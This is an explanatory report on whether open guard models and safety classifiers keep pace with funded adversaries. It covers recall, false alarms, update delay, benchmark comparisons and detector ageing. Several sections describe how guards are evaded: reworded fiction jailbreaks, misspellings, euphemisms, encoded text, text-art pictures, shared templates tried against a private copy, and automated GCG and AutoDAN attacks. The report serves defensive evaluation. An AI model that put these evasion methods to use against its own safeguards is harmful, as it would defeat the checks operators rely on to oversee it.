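# Can open safety classifiers and guard models keep pace with funded adversaries?

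## What are open guard models, and what would keeping pace mean?

A guard model, also called a safety classifier or guardrail model, labels the prompts sent to an AI system, or the system's responses, as allowed or not. It runs separately from the assistant it protects and is usually a much smaller language model. Companies use guard models because assistants trained to refuse harmful requests still answer some of them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes such classifiers as a primary layer of defence for large language models, in addition to the models' own safety training.

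An open guard model has weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) that anyone can download and run. A hospital or a two-person start-up can put one in front of its chatbot without paying a vendor, but an attacker can download the same weights. The most important attacker here is the funded adversary, who can pay for skilled staff, make many attempts and rehearse against a private copy of the defence. The projects that publish open guards mostly do not see the traffic of the services that run them.

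### Where a guard sits and what it returns

An operator can place a guard before the assistant, after it, or both. A guard in front checks the prompt and can stop it before the assistant answers, but it can use only the wording of the request. A guard behind the assistant checks the answer, so it can catch an attack that got past the first check, provided the harm is recognisable in the answer. Qwen, the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a version of its Qwen3Guard that does both. The user's prompt goes to the assistant and the guard at the same time, and the surrounding software halts the conversation or lets it continue. If it continues, the guard checks each token (a word or piece of a word) as the assistant generates it. For images, Google's *Safer and Multimodal* recommends its ShieldGemma 2 guard as an input filter for models that interpret pictures and as an output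 filter for models that make them.

Guard models return a label, a score, or both. Meta's Llama Guard 4 labels content "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories that unsafe content violates, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harm depends on context. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines a strict mode that treats controversial items as unsafe and a loose mode that treats them as safe.

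Behind a label there is often a number. *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on a guard from the French company Mistral AI, gives the calculation in full. The guard receives a piece of content and a yes/no question about it, for example whether the content promotes violence. The software takes the model's raw scores for the two possible answers, z_yes and z_no, and converts them into one safety score between 0 and 1:

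s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the raw score for "yes" is one point higher than the score for "no", s is about 0.73. If it is one point lower, s is about 0.27. At the default threshold of 0.5, the software flags the first item and passes the second. If an operator lowers the threshold to 0.2, the software flags both. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. Adjusting the threshold can't remove this tradeoff because it doesn't change the model's weights, which determine how items are ranked.

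An operator can block a flagged message, queue it for a person to review, or send it to a slower, more thorough model. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends the third option, with small, fast classifiers tuned for high recall screening all the content so that the slower guard model examines only what they flag.

### Moderation, jailbreaks and prompt injection

People use the term "guard model" for tools that do different jobs. Moderation checks whether content is harmful under some policy. Jailbreak detection checks whether an input is an attempt to make a model give help that it is trained or set up to refuse. Prompt-injection detection looks for instructions planted in outside material, such as a web page or email that the assistant reads for a user. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* defines injections as inputs that exploit how untrusted third-party data is mixed into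 a model's context window, and jailbreaks as instructions designed to override the model's safety features.

A blunt request for bomb-making instructions is harmful but is not a jailbreak. The same request inside a role-play is both. A hidden line on a web page that tells an assistant to forward the user's mail is a prompt injection, and it may contain nothing that a moderation model trained to detect violence and hate speech would flag.

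The makers divide this work differently. Qwen3Guard has eight categories of harm and a ninth label, "jailbreak", which it applies only to inputs. It categorizes an output by the harm in the response itself. Meta keeps attack detection in a separate product, Llama Prompt Guard 2, which labels text "benign" or "malicious" and comes in two very small sizes (86 million and 22 million parameters). Its predecessor had a separate label for injections, which Meta dropped for simplicity. Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the operator has to split longer documents and scan each piece. An operator can therefore learn little about one of these jobs from a recall figure for another. Funded adversaries put most of their effort into jailbreaks and injections, since they gain nothing from a harmful request that the assistant refuses.

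### The main open guards at the end of 2026

Most of the discussion concerns six families of guard models. The table gives the latest version of each and its size in billions of parameters (B), the learned numbers in a model.

| Guard | Maker | Size | Released | Licence | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | 12B | April 2025 | Llama 4 Community License | Fixed categories |
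| ShieldGemma 1 (text) and 2 (images) | Google | 2B, 9B, 27B; 4B | July 2024; March 2025 | Gemma terms, with prohibited uses | Predefined policies |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 0.6B, 4B, 8B | September 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Fixed categories |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | 21B, 117B | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Operator's written policy |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | IBM | 8B | April 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Built-in criteria, plus the operator's own |
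| Shieldstral 1.0 | Mistral AI | 3.8B | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Operator's written question |

Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence: anyone may use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. Meta and Google attach conditions of their own.

Some open guard models have been updated more recently than others. Hugging Face (2025), the main public site for downloading models, announced Llama Guard 4 on 29 April 2025, and Meta's developer site still listed that version in August 2026. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* lists no text guard later than the 2024 generation, but IBM released *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* (2026) this spring. New guards also continue to appear. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) introduced a 1.7-billion-parameter guard that scores several categories in one pass, fast enough for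 live chat. They wrote for ROOST, a non-profit that supports open safety tools, and for the company Musubi.

Most of these models need only modest hardware. Shieldstral runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard needs a data-centre chip, but OpenAI notes that a single Nvidia H100 is enough. The model uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token, which reduces the computation it needs but not the memory.

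The last column of the table shows the difference that matters most for updates. A guard with fixed categories has its definition of harm built into its weights. Llama Guard 4, for instance, follows a standard list of hazards from the industry consortium MLCommons, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*. According to OpenAI, developers build such classifiers by labeling thousands of examples under a policy and training on the labels. The classifier infers a boundary from what the flagged examples have in common, without access to the policy itself, so changing the policy means training again.

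A policy-following guard reads a written policy each time it runs. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on one such model, defines the guard's task as a function f(x, P) → (y, z, c), where x is the content and P = {r₁, …, rₙ} is the list of rules in force. The output y is "safe" or "unsafe", z is an optional written chain of reasoning, and c names the rule that the content broke. Since P is an input, an operator can change the rules without changing the model's weights. But someone has to recognize a new danger and write a rule for it, because under the paper's definition the guard may label a risk safe if no active rule covers it.

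Policy-following guards also cost more to run, at least when they reason at length, and they are not always more accurate. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. The two types also overlap. IBM lets users add their own criteria to Granite Guardian's built-in ones but warns that these need testing, and Google's *ShieldGemma model card* cautions that ShieldGemma 2 is highly sensitive to how the user words the safety principles.

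### Three measures of keeping pace

A guard keeps pace if it continues to stop attacks as attackers change them, without burdening its users more than they will accept. Three quantities measure this. Recall on new attacks is the share the guard catches of attacks its makers had not seen when they trained it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The update delay is the time from a new attack's first use until an operator has installed a guard that catches it.

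Each figure is misleading without the other two. A guard can get perfect recall by blocking everything, or avoid false positives by blocking nothing, and a project can ship an update every day and still miss most new attacks. A prompt is also only new if the guard could not have seen it. Public test prompts leak into training data and attackers can study them, so a guard tends to do better on them than on unseen prompts, and this difference is called the generalisation gap.

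The update delay has six parts. First, somebody must see the attack, which is hard for a project without telemetry, the data that deployed detectors send back about their inputs and decisions. Somebody must then confirm that the attack works and is harmful. The developers build a fix by collecting examples and retraining, or by rewriting a policy. They test the fix on both the attack and ordinary traffic, in case it now blocks harmless prompts, and then release it. Finally, each operator installs it. A vendor that runs its guard on its own servers controls all six steps and can make the last one almost instantaneous. An open project controls at most the middle steps, because it depends on outsiders to report attacks and on operators to replace the weights they downloaded. Two operators of the same open guard can therefore have very different delays, and the delay has no upper limit for an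 operator who never updates.

A simple model shows what the delay costs. Suppose an attack stays useful for T days, after which attackers abandon it or something else closes the hole, and suppose the update arrives L days after first use. The attack is then unopposed for this share of its life:

u = min(1, L/T)

If T is 10 days, a delay of 30 days makes L/T equal to 3 and u equal to 1, so the update arrives 20 days after the attack has stopped being useful. A delay of 16 hours makes u about 0.07, so the attack runs freely for one fifteenth of its useful life. Because u falls below 1 only when the delay is shorter than 10 days, a project that cuts its delay from 30 days to 12 gains nothing against this attack.

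"Unopposed" is too strong for a model that already catches part of what it has never seen. Let r₀ be recall on the attack before the update and r₁ recall after it. The share of attempts that get through over the attack's life is then

(1 − r₀) · u + (1 − r₁) · (1 − u)

If r₀ = 50% and r₁ = 90%, figures chosen only for illustration, half of all attempts get through at a 30-day delay and about 13% at a 16-hour delay. A guard with a 30-day delay that catches 90% from the start lets through only 10%. A guard can therefore keep pace through fast repair or good generalisation, and a project without staff on call would have to rely on generalisation.

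Most of what the model leaves out favours the attacker. It spreads attempts evenly over the attack's life, but a funded adversary who expects a fix can make most of them in the first hours. It also depends on somebody noticing the attack. An attacker who uses a method sparingly against a few targets may never be noticed, in which case L has no end.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Hostile prompts are a small minority of traffic on most services, so even a guard with a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are hostile, and its guard has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. The guard catches 90 of the hostile prompts. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about one in twelve of its alerts is correct.

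Better recall hardly helps, because even a guard that caught all 100 attacks would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 8.3% to 9.1%. For half the alerts to be real at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or nine in 100,000.

Security researchers have known the problem for a quarter of a century. Stefan Axelsson worked it through for intrusion detection systems, software that watches network traffic or computer logs and raises an alert when it finds signs of an attack. In 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site with a few dozen users, a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

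P(I|A) = P(I)·P(A|I) / [P(I)·P(A|I) + P(¬I)·P(A|¬I)]

where I stands for an intrusion, A for an alarm and ¬I for harmless activity. Here P(I) is only 2 in 100,000, so the false alarm rate P(A|¬I) dominates the result. Even a detector that misses nothing needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000 the figure falls to about 2%, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention well before that. A cut in the detection rate from 100% to 70%, at the stricter false alarm rate, moves the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

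The difficulty has persisted through several generations of technology. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, concluded that it remained in effect and that the field still had no clear definition of a "low" false alarm rate. Some newer work starts from the number of alerts that staff can handle. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives figures an operator can act on, reporting that a detection pipeline with Google's Gemini model at its end kept 61% of attacks at 5.8 false positives a day.

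Guard model papers more often report an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are harmful, on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set. The guard in the example above would score about 95 on a test with equal numbers of hostile and harmless prompts. With the same weights and threshold, it would score about 15 on the million prompts in the example.

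How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens after a prompt is flagged. If the guard simply refuses, it wrongly refuses 1,000 prompts in a million, which many services would accept. If an alert leads to a banned account or a report to the police, eleven wrong alerts for each right one is intolerable. The false alarms also affect the update delay, because a project that looks for new jailbreaks among its guard's alerts must read about 1,090 of them to find 90 attacks. Those alerts don't include the ten attacks that the guard missed, which would be the most useful for improving it.

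### Why intrusion detection is the closest precedent, and where it differs

Intrusion detection resembles the guard model problem in more than its statistics. In both fields, defenders screen a large, mostly harmless stream of inputs for attacks by people who adapt to the screening. Axelsson expected that wider use of detectors would bring more attacks on the detectors themselves. Many defenders in both fields also rely on tools that someone else wrote and have to fetch updates. Intrusion detection has had both free and paid suppliers for decades, so it provides evidence on funding, delay and quality that open guard models are too new to provide.

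Intrusion detection relies mainly on rules, or signatures, which are written patterns that identify known attacks. The alternative, anomaly detection, models normal activity and flags departures from it. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) describes signature systems as precise on known attacks but unable to catch new variants, and anomaly detectors as able to catch unknown attacks but more prone to false alarms. Guard models fall between the two because they learn from labelled examples of known attacks but also judge inputs that match none of them exactly.

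The largest difference is that a guard model can generalise. A narrow rule catches nothing until somebody has written it, so r₀ in the exposure model is close to zero and the defender bears the full harm of the delay. A guard model may catch a new jailbreak on its first day because the jailbreak resembles older ones. To the extent that it does, the record of intrusion detection overstates the harm that slow updates do to guards. Generalisation has a drawback in intrusion detection too, as the field learned early. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) warned that broadening a signature to catch more variations immediately raises the risk of false alarms.

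Guard models are harder to repair than rule-based systems. An analyst can read a rule, see why a variant slipped past, and change one line, knowing that every other rule still works as before. Nobody can do this with a guard model's billions of learned weights. Retraining a guard on one new jailbreak can change its answers to unrelated prompts, so the developers have to test the whole model again. A policy-following guard restores some of this control because people can read and edit its written policy, but how the model applies that policy still depends on its weights.

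The two fields also differ in how far people agree on what counts as an attack. A program that exploits a flaw to take over a server is hostile on almost any network. The *Shieldstral* report observes that content suited to a cybersecurity research tool could do serious harm on a mental health platform. Operators of the same open guard may therefore disagree about whether it should have flagged a prompt it let through. That disagreement slows the confirming step and makes one operator's reports less useful to others than a shared detection rule would be.

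## How well do open guard models detect attacks today?

The best open guards catch more than 90% of plainly worded harmful requests and flag few harmless ones. They do much worse when the request is disguised or reworded, and the guards that best detect disguised harmful requests also tend to flag harmless disguised text. A guard's scores vary widely between tests, largely because the tests' contents differ.

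### Offensive text and deliberate attacks

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) is one of the largest recent comparisons, but it contains very few attacks. It tested 14 open guards on 79,331 samples, 54.7% of them unsafe. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, catching 83.97% of the unsafe samples. Llama Guard 4, which is three times its size, caught 33%, and the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 25%. Across all 14 guards, size and recall were almost unrelated.

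Qwen3Guard's lead came with many false alarms. Based on its recall and precision (the share of flagged items that are truly harmful), it flagged 46% of the harmless samples, compared with 11% for Llama Guard 4 and 7% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Its lead also depends on Harsh and colleagues having scored it in strict mode. In loose mode, its recall would have been 46.75% and it would have ranked tenth.

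About 85% of the samples, including all the harmless ones, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text. These samples counted as unsafe if Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, had rated them above 0.5 out of 1. A guard could therefore score lower for disagreeing with Perspective API about whether a rude sentence was unsafe. gpt-oss-safeguard had a recall of 61% on suicide and self-harm but 9% on profanity, which is not an attack on an AI system.

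Only 257 samples, or 0.3%, came from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two collections of requests that assistants should refuse. The researchers had already removed requests about cybercrime and illegal goods, which they classed as security rather than safety. Of the 103 remaining HarmBench requests, Llama Guard 4 caught 92% and gpt-oss-safeguard caught 81%. The overall scores therefore mainly measure how well guards moderate offensive text, and are weak evidence of how a guard would fare against a funded adversary.

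The same guards rank quite differently on plain harmful requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested them on 1,100 unambiguously harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. None of the three researchers sells a guard, and the UK AI Security Institute gave them a grant. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught 89% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, while Llama Guard 4 caught 70%. The 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma went in the opposite direction, falling from 45% in the workshop benchmark to 18%. An operator who relied on either ranking alone could easily choose a poor guard.

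### The generalisation gap

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new, included to test the guards on prompts that could not have been in their training data. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

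With 145 new prompts, the margin of error is about 8.2 points either way. Qwen3Guard's accuracy on prompts of this kind could therefore be between about 26% and 42%, still far below 91%. Granite's 6.5-point loss is within the margin, so it may be due to chance.

Another problem, which the margin of error does not cover, is that accuracy counts harmful and harmless prompts together, and the two sets have different mixes. Of the 1,300 public prompts, 500 were harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, an apparent gap of more than 30 points. Recall on the harmful prompts alone is a fairer comparison. It can be calculated from Young's totals to within a few points, depending on how each guard judged the ten harmless new prompts.

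| Guard | Accuracy, public / new | Recall, public | Recall, new | Harmless prompts misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% / 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 9% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% / 41.5% | 83–85% | 37–44% | 8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% / 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% / 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% | 4% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% / 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34% |
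| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% / 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 3% |

The recall columns are approximate because the study's list of sources contains 100 more harmless prompts than its total allows, but they still affect how to interpret the reported gaps. Llama Guard 3 8B has a reported gap of 26 points, yet it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Only the three guards that did best on public prompts had large drops in recall, and they still caught at least as many new prompts as Llama Guard 3.

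The table gives little support for Young's suggestion that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may suit services that expect new attacks because its gap is small. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B had about the same recall on new prompts and misjudged a third as many harmless ones. The 3.2 model also answered the prompt instead of labelling it in 11% of cases, which an operator's software would have to handle.

The strongest guards may have dropped so far because they had been trained on the public prompts, some of which had circulated since 2022. Young considers this likely but says the data cannot prove it. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a small open detector called protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, another public collection. The zero may only reflect that protectai-v2 is designed to detect prompt injection, while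 the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench are mostly direct requests.

Leakage can also happen without shared prompts. Waibl and colleagues found that a small Mistral model caught 97% of their harmful prompts, some of which another Mistral model had written. After a third model paraphrased those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially.

The new prompts may also have been harder, or not harmful at all. Examples in the study's appendix include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed and one about how lockpicking works, for a locksmith's apprenticeship. Both are among the "boundary cases", and in the error table nearly 88% of the guards' verdicts on that group are classed as harmful content wrongly allowed. Other prompts ask a shop to bend its returns policy, which breaks no rule in a typical list of hazards. Many operators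 would want their guard to allow all of these, so some of the measured gap is probably correct behaviour. The study's attacks were also written with the expectation that they would succeed.

A third explanation is narrow training data, where a guard learns the wording of known attacks but not what makes them harmful. The best evidence comes from *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, in which Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 models for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, using 100 very unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. One published attack, which wraps a request in fiction, got at most 2% of the unsafe prompts past four Granite Guardian models. Bassani and Sanchez then reworded the attack, keeping its logic and the requests the same. An attacker who could pick the best of five versions for each prompt would get 29% to 98% of the unsafe prompts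 past the same four models. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the figure rose from 15% to 68%.

The underlying requests had not changed, so the jump cannot be due to harder requests. Either the guards had trained on the original attack or they had learned its surface features from something similar. In both cases, an easy rewording undid much of the protection. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) addresses leakage more directly by drawing its test prompts from new threats in live traffic.

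These results give a rough value for r₀, the recall on unseen attacks in the exposure model. Qwen3Guard's recall on the new prompts was around 30%, and Llama Guard 3 8B caught 32% of the requests in the reworded attack. The true value will vary by attack, and the harmless prompts in the new set probably make Qwen3Guard look worse than it is.

### Disguised requests and the false alarms they cause

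Simple disguises also get unsafe prompts past guard models. In early 2025, Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for more than half of all guard model downloads from Hugging Face. Bassani and Sanchez found that it missed 1 of their 100 unsafe prompts in plain English, but 20 when the prompts contained misspellings, about 30 when the key words were camouflaged, and 32 when euphemisms replaced direct language. When the text was encoded, it detected none of the prompts, and neither did 11 of the other 14 models.

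Repeated attempts matter even more for a funded adversary. The researchers collected 84 jailbreak templates that people had shared online. On average, a template got 10% of the 100 unsafe prompts past Llama Guard 3 8B, so the guard's recall was 90%. But every prompt got past the guard with at least one of the templates. An attacker with a private copy of the guard can find that template without sending the service any failed attempts.

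The Granite Guardian models resisted the templates far better, missing at most 8% of the prompts even when the attacker could choose among all 84 templates. They also flagged between 22% and 85% of harmless requests placed inside the same templates, which suggests that they were reacting to the template rather than the request. Ordinary typing errors also caused false alarms. The four models flagged 1% to 3% of clean harmless prompts, but 7% to 62% of the same prompts with typing errors in the key words, depending on the model and the kind of error. Many of these false alarms would affect people who type badly or write English as a second language.

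Waibl and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested detectors built specifically for jailbreaks or prompt injection on a much larger set of 19,049 prompts. The median detector flagged 50% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. General-purpose language models, when asked whether the prompt was harmful, flagged 14%. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, had the highest recall, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests.

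How much these false positives matter depends on what the detector is meant to do. For Prompt Guard 2, flagging a harmless question inside a jailbreak may be correct under Meta's own definition. Ordinary users also seldom write such prompts. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), PromptGuard flagged only 0.6% of a different set of harmless prompts. The very high false positive rates therefore poorly predict how many customers would have harmless prompts flagged. They are better evidence that the detectors recognise the form of known attacks, which an attacker can change.

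Newer guards are still weak against encoded text. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards, including Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, and found that none defended effectively against encoded requests. Two of the smaller Qwen3Guard models had an F1 score of zero when judging the written reasoning of assistants attacked this way. Pictures made of text characters are also hard to detect. Waibl and colleagues tested 19 systems, and 17 caught fewer than half of these pictures.

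An attack that gets past the guard may still not produce a useful answer, because the assistant behind it can misinterpret or refuse the request. Most of these tests measure only whether the guard detects the attack, and the guard is usually one of several layers of defence.

### Open guards against commercial services

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, compares open guards with a commercial moderation service, OpenAI's omni-moderation, on 7,232 prompts. The company describes the analysis as independent. It produced the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes four of the model lines included.

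All three of its test sets have been public since 2023 or 2024, so the makers of newer guards could have trained on them. The headline score is a simple average of three F1 scores, so the 450 prompts in XSTest count as much as 5,083 real prompts from a public chatbot. Many of the XSTest prompts are harmless questions that contain alarming words. Only about 7% of the chatbot prompts are toxic, which makes that set the closest to ordinary traffic.

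Waibl and colleagues included more commercial services and wrote many of their own prompts. Their figures for plain harmful requests appear below.

| System | Access | Recall | False positive rate | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Open | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Open | 93.1% | 0.3% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, smaller version | Open | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
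| Llama Guard 4 | Open | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Open | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |
| Lakera Guard | Commercial | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted to act as a guard | Commercial | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Commercial | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Microsoft Azure text analysis | Commercial | 52.9% | 1.7% | Not timed |

The best open guards beat all three commercial moderation services in this comparison, and they matched GPT-5.2 in a fifth of the time. The Azure figure comes from a single run, and the speed comparison favours guards run on the researchers' own machines, whose timings include no network delay. Qwen3Guard's lead again depends on strict mode, since its recall in loose mode was 82.3%.

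The zeros in the false positive column are also uncertain, because the test used only 300 harmless prompts. A guard that flags none of them could still have a true false positive rate of up to 1.3%, or 13,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. In the earlier example, the rate had to be about 0.009% for half the alerts to be real, and 300 prompts are too few to tell whether any guard comes near that.

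On jailbreaks, the important difference was between small detectors and large general-purpose models. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% with a false positive rate of 15.9%, and OpenAI's open general-purpose model gpt-oss-120b caught 88.2%. An operator can therefore get close to the best commercial recall with open weights, but must run a much bigger and slower model on every prompt. The jailbreak tests did not include Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard 4 or Granite Guardian. *GuardrailAgent* did test Llama Guard 4 on jailbreaks, and the model's detection rate ranged from 49% to 100% depending on the method.

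A small open model does well at detecting prompt injection. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of harmless inputs, while Lakera Guard caught 95.6% of injections and flagged 14.4% of harmless inputs. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2% of injections, although Waibl and colleagues had asked those models to look for harm, not injections. Both injection sets were already public, so the detectors may have scored higher because their training data overlapped with the test data.

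Other comparisons come from companies or research groups promoting their own guards. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective API scored below 1% on specialised prompts about finance, medicine and law, while the paper's own guard scored above 90%. General moderation services may well be weak on such material, but the same team built both the test and the top-scoring guard. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) shows that a team's own tests can affect its guard's ranking. Its developers compared 35 guards and took unusual care, reserving one test set until the end and checking the others for overlap with their training data. Their guard still came third overall but fifth when they counted only the public tests.

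There is less evidence about closed systems than the table suggests. Young left out commercial services because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Waibl and colleagues could not include the classifiers that Anthropic runs around its own models, because Anthropic does not offer them separately to other operators. The comparisons are therefore between open guards and moderation services that anyone can buy or use, and they omit some of the defences on which AI companies spend the most.

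## How quickly does a guard model go out of date?

While attackers rework familiar jailbreaks, a guard loses accuracy slowly, by about 0.6 percentage points a month in the most careful measurement so far. When attackers switch to a different kind of jailbreak, the guard can fail immediately. Most guard tests can't show either effect because they mix old and new attacks. In an extreme case, a detector in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) scored 100% on a random sample from the same pool as its training data. About 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. To measure ageing, researchers need dated attacks and a detector trained only on the earlier ones.

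### A detector frozen for nine months

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assembles 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The jailbreaks are templates meant to make an assistant answer whatever harmful request the user inserts.

About 900 of the jailbreaks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers confirmed them by hand. The other 3,000 are a reconstruction of what people probably used. The researchers took 76 templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, and estimated each template's daily popularity from archived vote counts. They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. Half the draws favoured templates with the most votes, to imitate casual users, and half favoured those gaining votes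 fastest, to imitate users who follow the latest tricks. Nearly every jailbreak got a different harmful request, so a detector could not succeed by memorising them.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the first month of human-labelled data and then froze it. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, and averaged about 4%, plus or minus two points, over the whole period. A second detector, retrained weekly on its own labels, missed 0.3%, and retraining on human labels for every prompt did no better.

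The frozen detector still caught 94.5% of jailbreaks in the last month, but the data made its task easier. The 3,000 prompts came from at most 76 templates, so each template appears about 40 times on average, and a detector that recognises one copy will probably recognise the rest. The Llama model also dates from 2024, and its original training text may have included jailbreaks that people posted in 2023. At a looser false positive rate of 1%, Meta's Prompt Guard, which the researchers did not retrain, missed 13.1% of the jailbreaks, while the frozen detector missed 2%. How closely a guard's training data match the attacks can therefore matter more than whether the guard is nine months old.

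### Why self-labelling depends on gradual change

Self-labelling means retraining a detector on its own verdicts. In week k, last week's detector f₍ₖ₋₁₎ gives each new prompt x a label:

ŷ = 1 (jailbreak) if f₍ₖ₋₁₎(x) ≥ τ, otherwise ŷ = 0 (harmless)

Here τ is the detector's threshold. The developers treat the labels as correct, so nobody has to read the new prompts. They add the labelled prompts to all the earlier ones and train the next detector on the whole collection.

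Suppose a known jailbreak asks the assistant to play a character who has no rules, and users share a version with half the sentences rewritten. The detector still flags it because the other half hasn't changed. Retraining on the full prompt teaches the detector to associate the rewritten sentences with jailbreaks too, so it can then catch a version that keeps only those. This works as long as each week's variants overlap enough with earlier ones. In 2023 they did, and Piet and colleagues found the detector's labels were almost identical to human labels.

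When an attack is unlike any before it, the detector doesn't recognise it and labels the prompt harmless. The prompt enters the training data with that label, and the next round of training reinforces the mistake. The researchers tested GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were not in their dataset. Both use software to search for text that makes a model comply. The self-labelling detector caught 12% of the GCG prompts and 9% of the AutoDAN prompts.

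Self-labelling also needs a good starting detector. With one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-labelling detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector that was never retrained. That half-point difference may be chance, because the researchers ran each variant only once. A detector retrained on human labels every week caught 99.8%. At a 0.3% false positive rate, weekly self-labelling raised the share caught from 95.5% to 97.3%, but retraining every two months brought no improvement.

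Attempts to save computing time were also disappointing. When the researchers started with a full month of labels but retrained on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about, recall fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, about the same as without retraining. Even the full method needs a continuous supply of live prompts, so each operator would have to retrain its own copy.

### Finding jailbreaks by what they unlock

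Piet and colleagues' second method, active monitoring, ignores a prompt's wording and tests whether it unlocks requests that an assistant should refuse. It has three steps:

1. A moderation service checks the assistant's answers, and the method continues only with prompts that drew a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. This succeeded 95% of the time in a separate test.
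3. The software inserts ten other requests into the suspected jailbreak, each for a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small assistant. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the method classes the prompt as a jailbreak.

Counting kinds of harm excludes two common false alarms. Some long prompts produce the same harmful story whatever request the software inserts, so they score only one. In others, the assistant happened to answer a harmful request without any jailbreak, and it will usually refuse the ten replacements.

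Active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer, at a false positive rate of 1%. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, including those that failed. Its accuracy did not decline over the ten months. It caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts, four to five times as many as the self-labelling detector.

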